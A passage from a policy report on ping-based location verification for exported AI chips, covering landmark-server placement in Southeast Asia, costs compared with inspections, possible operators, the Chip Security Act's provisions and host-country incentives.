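A site in Singapore can't check Hanoi or Taipei. Hanoi is about 2,200 km away, so a round trip would take 22 milliseconds even over perfectly straight fibre, and Taipei is farther.

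Delays measured elsewhere give a sense of how demanding the limits are.

| Measured round trip | Singapore's limit | Taipei's limit | Hanoi's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 ms, machine with a B200 chip to the nearest public server | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2.98 ms, machine with a V100 chip to the nearest reliable server | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 9.33 ms, Tokyo to Osaka | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 36 ms, Hong Kong to Singapore | Fail | Fail | Fail |

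The results are the same at fibre and vacuum speed. The last row shows the kind of chip the test should catch, since a chip in Hong Kong would respond far too slowly to pass the test in Singapore. The V100's server was near enough for most purposes, but a connection as slow as the V100's would leave an honest owner in a border city such as Taipei or Hanoi unable to prove the chip's location.

At typical internet speed, a foreign landmark can work only if its distance from the chip is less than twice the chip's distance from the border of restricted territory. This is because the landmark must be less than two-thirds as far from the chip as it is from the border, and its distance from the border can't exceed its distance from the chip plus the chip's distance from the border.

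Under this rule, a landmark for Hanoi must be within 280 km. Vientiane, the capital of Laos, is about 480 km away and Bangkok nearly 1,000 km, so neither would work. For Taipei the maximum is 340 km, and Yonaguni, a small Japanese island, is about 160 km away. Yonaguni is about 330 km from China, so the fibre limit for a reply from China is 3.3 milliseconds, while the expected reply time from Taipei is 2.4 milliseconds. But a landmark there would work only if a fairly direct cable connected the island to Taipei.

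A cautious plan for the four cities might have six landmarks.

| Chips in | Landmarks | If the local host interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | One in Singapore, one in Johor Bahru | Use the Johor Bahru landmark |
| Johor Bahru | The same two | Use the Singapore landmark |
| Taipei | Two in separate buildings | Send the inspector based in Taipei |
| Hanoi | Two in separate buildings | Send inspectors from abroad |

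Singapore and Johor Bahru share two landmarks and meet the requirement with k set to 1. Taipei and Hanoi need two landmarks each and still don't meet it, because both landmarks in each city depend on the same host government. The second landmark protects against a broken cable or a bribed technician, but inspections have to protect against tampering by the government. BIS had an export control officer in Taipei in mid-2025 but none in Vietnam.

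The plan covers only those cities. Taichung is about 130 km from Taipei, so a large data centre there would need another landmark. The total would grow quickly in Taiwan, but the two landmarks near the Singapore strait could also cover Kuala Lumpur.

For chips that the November rule confines to Johor, the two landmarks can still show that the chips aren't in China, but not which side of the strait they are on. The regulator would have to rely mainly on inspections for that.

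### What landmarks would cost

IAPS estimated that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance, but called these numbers extremely tentative. It expected the whole location-checking system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

If "several dozen" means, for example, 36 or 48 servers, the server costs are broadly consistent with that total, except at the top of the range.

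| Servers | Years | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | $270,000 | $810,000 |
| 36 | 5 | $414,000 | $1,278,000 |
| 48 | 3 | $360,000 | $1,080,000 |
| 48 | 5 | $552,000 | $1,704,000 |

Avellar and Grunewald estimate a much higher cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million to develop the chips' firmware. They cite the 2024 IAPS report, but its server estimates are far lower. Their range matches a later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

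The later estimate therefore assumes both more servers and a higher price per server. Spread over five years, the original figures come to between $2,300 and $7,100 per server per year, so the later figure of $25,000 is roughly 4 to 11 times as much. Transformer doesn't say what the higher price includes. The "$1 million" originally covered the whole system but now covers only the firmware.

The original prices may be realistic for a small pilot, especially if the regulator rents ordinary cloud servers, but they look too low for landmarks that have to withstand a hostile government. IAPS assumed off-the-shelf servers with protection such as caged racks. A sealed enclosure that erases the server's key would cost more, and someone would have to inspect it. If each visit cost $2,000 (an invented figure), monthly inspections of 40 landmarks would cost $960,000 a year, almost four times IAPS's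 highest estimate for the servers' annual running costs.

By these estimates, the servers in the six-landmark plan would cost between $69,000 and $213,000 over five years at the original prices, or $750,000 at $25,000 a year per landmark. Even the highest total is less than the value of two of the AI servers that Malaysian customs seized in October.

The cost looks larger when compared with the regulator's budget. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put BIS's spending on export enforcement at about $55 million a year. A global landmark network would have cost 5% to 23% of that. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS as a whole for fiscal year 2027, but they say even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

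Landmarks could also save money. CNAS proposes that buyers prove their chips' locations electronically within a month of shipment, replacing some of the visits exporters now make to data centres. But a poorly placed landmark could create more work than it saves, because someone has to follow up on every chip that fails the location check.

An extra landmark will often pay for itself by reducing false alarms. Suppose a hub has 5,000 honest chips and 20% fail the location check because the nearest landmark is too far away. If a nearer one cuts the failure rate to 5%, there are 750 fewer chips to investigate. At $25,000 a year, the new landmark saves money if investigating each chip would have cost more than about $33. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this, using as few landmarks as possible could cost more than it saves.

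### Are landmarks better value than inspections?

In a 2026 study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared the two methods. They had already ruled out the others they reviewed, including video inspections and inventory tools, as not secure enough.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

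That is a strong result, but the number of scenarios is little evidence that their assumptions were right. If every scenario overestimated the price of inspections, for example, running 10 million of them would not correct the error. The interview doesn't give the costs, smuggling rates or detection rates that the researchers used. The treatment of chips that have stopped replying is especially important. Such a chip may be in China, but it may also be in storage, and a model that counted every one as a detected diversion would favour landmarks.

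Inspections might compete with a monitoring network on cost at sites that hold many chips. A network that cost $12.5 million a year and monitored 500,000 chips would cost $25 per chip. An annual inspection would match that at $25,000 for a data centre with 1,000 chips, but at only $500 for a reseller with 20. If the network cost only $2.5 million a year, these break-even prices would fall to $5,000 and $100.

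Inspectors might well be able to check a large data centre for less than $25,000, but could hardly visit a small reseller abroad for $500. Landmarks also check chips throughout the year, whereas an owner could move chips in the months between annual visits. Landmarks are therefore likely to have the greatest advantage over inspections where chips are spread among many small owners, provided the chips are switched on.

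CSET's researchers still see physical inspections as a useful supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results. Landmarks can make these inspections more productive. In the earlier example of 200 diverted chips among 10,000, well-placed landmarks narrowed the search to a follow-up list in which 29% of the chips had been diverted. Inspectors working from that list would find about 14 times as many diverted chips as they would by checking the same number of chips at random.

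## Who would run the sites, and why would host countries accept them?

Nvidia is closer than anyone else to running a location-checking network for AI chips, but it would be reporting on its own customers. It would be safer for Nvidia to supply the software, an independent operator to run the landmark servers, and BIS to set the time limits and carry out inspections. A regulator can usually rent a landmark server without asking the host government, but it needs permission to send inspectors. Host governments have the most reason to agree if monitored chips become easier to buy.

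### What Nvidia already runs

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, free software to help customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they are authorised to be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software was originally optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to verify their chips' identity and location with it for BIS audits.

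Nvidia said its Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That number is about a sixth the size of the reported stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong, and it doesn't show how many chips have had their location checked. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that Nvidia also promotes the software for monitoring the health of GPU systems, so some customers may use it only for that.

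The announcement doesn't give the time limits, how often the check wrongly fails a chip, or the number and location of the servers that measure the delays. Without these details, outsiders can't work out whether the tool could tell a chip in Seoul from one in North Korea. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026).

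The new requirement also leaves out many buyers. In the Super Micro case, the company that allegedly sent servers to China had claimed to be their final user, not a cloud provider. Nvidia's description of the requirement includes no start date and no penalty for removing the software.

### Choosing an operator

The comparison below is an original analysis of five possible operators.

| Operator | Who must trust it | What it could hide | What a host could demand |
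|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | BIS | Failed checks by large customers | Local data storage, no reports to Washington |
| BIS | Chip owners and host governments | Its own errors, or leniency towards a favoured country | Limits on what it collects, notice of inspections |
| Accredited auditor | BIS and chip owners | Problems at a client that pays it | A local licence and local staff |
| Commercial location firm | BIS and chip makers | Where a server really is, or who controls it | Its logs, or the removal of a server |
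| Group of states | Every member | Diversion by a member's own companies | Membership and equal treatment |

Nvidia controls its chips' built-in software and can recognise their keys, so a monitoring network would be hard to run without its help. But Nvidia could lose future sales if it reported a customer for diversion. Lawmakers also have doubts about the company. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that chip measures gained momentum after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

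BIS doesn't profit from chip sales, and it already holds the licences that chip locations have to be checked against. But chip owners abroad may see a BIS server as the equipment of a foreign law-enforcement agency. Auditors may be more welcome, but an auditor who depends on a data centre for next year's contract has a reason to overlook missing chips. BIS could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on exports.

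A commercial location firm could start fastest because it may already have servers in many cities. One such firm, WonderNetwork, supplied the delay data in the Osaka example. BIS would have to verify each server's location, since registered locations can be wrong.

Host countries might find a group of states the easiest operator to accept, since they could join it, but it would probably be the slowest to set up. The test-ban network took decades to build, and members of a chip-monitoring group would have to agree on which countries to treat as restricted. American allies don't always agree on that.

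Splitting the work would make it harder for any one operator to hide a result. BIS could schedule and number every check, and the landmark could send each signed timing to BIS and the chip maker at the same time. A missing number would show that someone had dropped a result. BIS could also install a few of its own chips at secret addresses to test whether the operator reported them correctly. This would catch a careless operator, but not one that lied only about a particular customer.

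### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, choose the method. The provisions below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June for the annual defence bill. Negotiators may have changed some of them since.

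The Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sold abroad for use in data centres. Several kinds would count:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable
- ping-based location verification through "a trusted landmark server"
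- any other method, or combination of methods, that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

By "attestations", the bill means company statements, not the cryptographic proofs that landmarks use. The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

The text doesn't specify where the landmark servers should be, how many there should be or who should run them. Commerce could satisfy the law without any, using only audits and company statements, though CSET's cost comparison would favour landmarks.

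The choice of method would still affect where to place the sites. If American cloud companies could satisfy the law with statements, landmarks would mostly serve foreign companies' data centres. A site near a Malaysian neocloud would then be more useful than one near a larger Microsoft data centre.

The test is also narrower than BIS's current rules. Each method has to show that a chip hasn't been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that the Secretary names. China qualifies, but Malaysia and Singapore don't unless the Secretary adds them. The nearest forbidden country to Singapore would then be Myanmar, which is also under an arms embargo and is about 1,100 km away, calculated from a map. A landmark in Singapore could allow about 11 milliseconds for a reply at fibre speed, instead of a fifth of a millisecond. Thailand would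 be harder, because Myanmar's border is only about 140 km from Bangkok, so a landmark there would need replies within 1.4 milliseconds at fibre speed.

The main requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A smuggled chip already running in Shenzhen wouldn't need a mechanism unless someone sold it again. Commerce could still try to verify the location of any exported chip and could keep a record of its location and current user, though it wouldn't have to.

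### How long it would take

These are the deadlines in the June version. The dates assume, for illustration, that the bill becomes law on 20 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the planned methods | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | One year | 20 December 2027 |
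| First assessment of possible improvements | Two years | 20 December 2028 |
| Requirement for those improvements, if Commerce wants one | Two years after the assessment | 20 December 2030 |

The original Senate bill (U.S. Congress) set a shorter deadline, giving Commerce 180 days to require location verification, and left the choice less open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the new deadlines are far too long and that "periodic" inspections would give dishonest owners time to move chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. Commerce could write that into its rule without any change to the bill.

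A smaller change between March and June could matter more for landmarks. The March version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June version, the rule "may" include that duty. Chips that don't respond are the best lead a landmark network can provide, so BIS would lose much of the benefit if companies didn't have to report them.

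Commerce could also waive any of the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers hadn't solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 9 December 2026. A House committee had approved it as a separate bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then sought to attach it to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which Congress is much less likely to abandon. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

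The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House version includes the Chip Security Act, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes separate House and Senate versions, so the final wording could still change.

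Another part of the package would make diversion easier for any monitoring site to identify. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A Blackwell chip responding from Shenzhen would then be strong evidence of diversion, whereas an H200 there might have been exported under licence.

### Is tracking feasible?

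In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

Newsroom America adds that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But his account is supported by a rudimentary version already demonstrated on H100s and by Nvidia's current plan to require its own location tool. "Infeasible" therefore looks like an overstatement, at least for showing that a chip is outside a distant country.

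The objection that the method is untested is harder to dismiss. A demonstration can show that a chip can sign a reply and send it quickly, but not how many of 500,000 honest chips would fail in routine use. That number depends on where the landmarks are and how each data centre connects to the internet. The bill would partly address this by requiring Commerce to study feasibility and cost before proposing a rule. Commerce would learn more if it ran a pilot during those 270 days.

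### Would tracking make chips less secure?

*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that building location verification into chips could make the systems that run on them vulnerable, including those of allied countries that rely on American technology. Any new way for outsiders to communicate with a chip could contain a flaw, and a flaw in software that every data centre has to install would attract attackers.

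Huizenga's version offers some protection because it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything else that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Nor does it direct Commerce to require location features that need physical changes to hardware. But it doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring any of these, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

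These limits have drawbacks too. The lease in *5G CATS*, which stops a chip from computing after it fails a location check, would probably count as a kill switch. The hardware limit could also stop Commerce from using this law to demand better protection for the chips' secret keys.

Much of the security risk depends on how much the software does. A location check needs only the chip's identity, a random challenge, a signed reply and a time. A program that also reports temperature and workload has more code to attack and reveals more about the owner's business. The safest design would let an owner install the location check without the rest.

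The registry creates a different danger, because a list of every AI chip's location and user would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Overseas customers might not want the US government to have it either. Landmark operators don't need to see the list, since they could work with chip numbers alone while BIS kept the owners' names on a separate system.

### Renting a server or opening an office

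BIS or a contractor can rent a landmark from a data centre under an ordinary commercial contract, which in most countries needs no special government permission. The H100 demonstration used such a contract with Google. Chip owners can agree to answer the pings as a condition of sale.

An inspection office needs the host country's consent because its staff carry out official work on foreign soil. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. An American official who enters a Malaysian warehouse to enforce American law breaks that rule unless Malaysia agrees. Even officials based at an embassy depend on the host, which can limit the embassy's size and expel a diplomat without giving a reason.

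It is less clear whether running a server that sends messages and times the replies counts as exercising state power, especially if a private company owns the server and the chip's owner has agreed to take part. A government that disliked the practice could ban the service or order the data centre to end the contract without settling that question.

Quietly renting servers therefore works well for a trial but poorly for a permanent network. If a host government discovered that BIS was secretly using dozens of servers, it might shut them all down and stop cooperating on inspections as well. Telling the government in advance takes some time and risks a refusal, but BIS would learn early which places it needed to check from across a border.

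### What a host gets in return

The clearest incentive is access to chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. This shows that buyers with close government ties will accept some oversight in exchange for chips, though it doesn't show that their governments would accept landmarks.

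The Chip Security Act could make such exchanges more common, because it would require Commerce to tell Congress whether it recommends more flexible export rules for countries where chips have security mechanisms. The November rule also gives BIS more to offer. Most buyers in the five countries it added now need a licence, and BIS could grant licences faster to those who take part.

Some sellers already think this way. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and added another layer of compliance for properly vetted customers. But he said the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help get approvals.

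A faster licence could easily be worth more than a landmark costs. Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 chips at $37,500 each, and taking part in location checks shortens its wait by 60 days. If the company has already paid for the chips and its capital costs 10% a year, the shorter wait saves about $616,000. The highest published estimate of a landmark's cost is $25,000 a year. The waiting time and interest rate are invented, but the saving would still exceed the cost under quite different assumptions.

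Landmarks could also help a government enforce its own law. Malaysia's permit rule requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before AI chips leave or pass through the country. Malaysian customs can check the shipments it finds, but it has no easy way to learn that chips sold to a local company have disappeared. A list of chips that had never responded from Malaysia would give customs officers a starting point for investigations. The officers might value a landmark more if BIS shared those results with them.

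If BIS shared its findings with the host, a corrupt official could warn the companies under suspicion, and they could move their remaining chips before inspectors arrived. To reduce this risk, BIS could share national totals every month and withhold company names until it and the host were ready to inspect together.

### Why a host might refuse

Data laws could hinder monitoring even where the government is friendly. The June version of the bill would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, and to be flexible where needed. A landmark that sent out only chip numbers and times would raise fewer problems than one that exported customer records. China is likely to be the hardest case, because its 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations there from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official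 approval. A Chinese company with licensed H200s might therefore need Beijing's permission to prove to BIS that it still had them.

A host may also object that the arrangement is one-sided. The bill doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so Malaysia would accept monitoring that American data centres don't face. BIS could ease this objection by giving the host a copy of the results from its own territory and letting its experts examine the landmark's software. It shouldn't give the host the signing key or a veto over which chips to check, because either would let a dishonest government protect a smuggler.

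China has shown that it dislikes location tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. After Malaysia signed a trade deal with the United States in October 2025 that included commitments on export controls, China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had serious concerns about parts of the deal. The complaint covered much more than chips, so it is only indirect evidence of how China would react to a landmark in Johor.

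Host countries will find it easier to refuse monitoring sites as Chinese chips improve. Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology, according to a headline on Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A government with two suppliers can manage without one for a while, although it would still want Nvidia's chips if they were much better.

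BIS can use threats as well as rewards. Under its October 2022 policy, it can blacklist companies whose governments block end-use checks, and it could write a similar rule for landmarks. But a country that accepted a landmark only under threat would have little reason to report a break-in or repair a cable quickly. A written agreement that tied a set licensing benefit to each working landmark would give the host a continuing reason to protect and maintain it, and both governments would know in advance what happens if the server stops responding.
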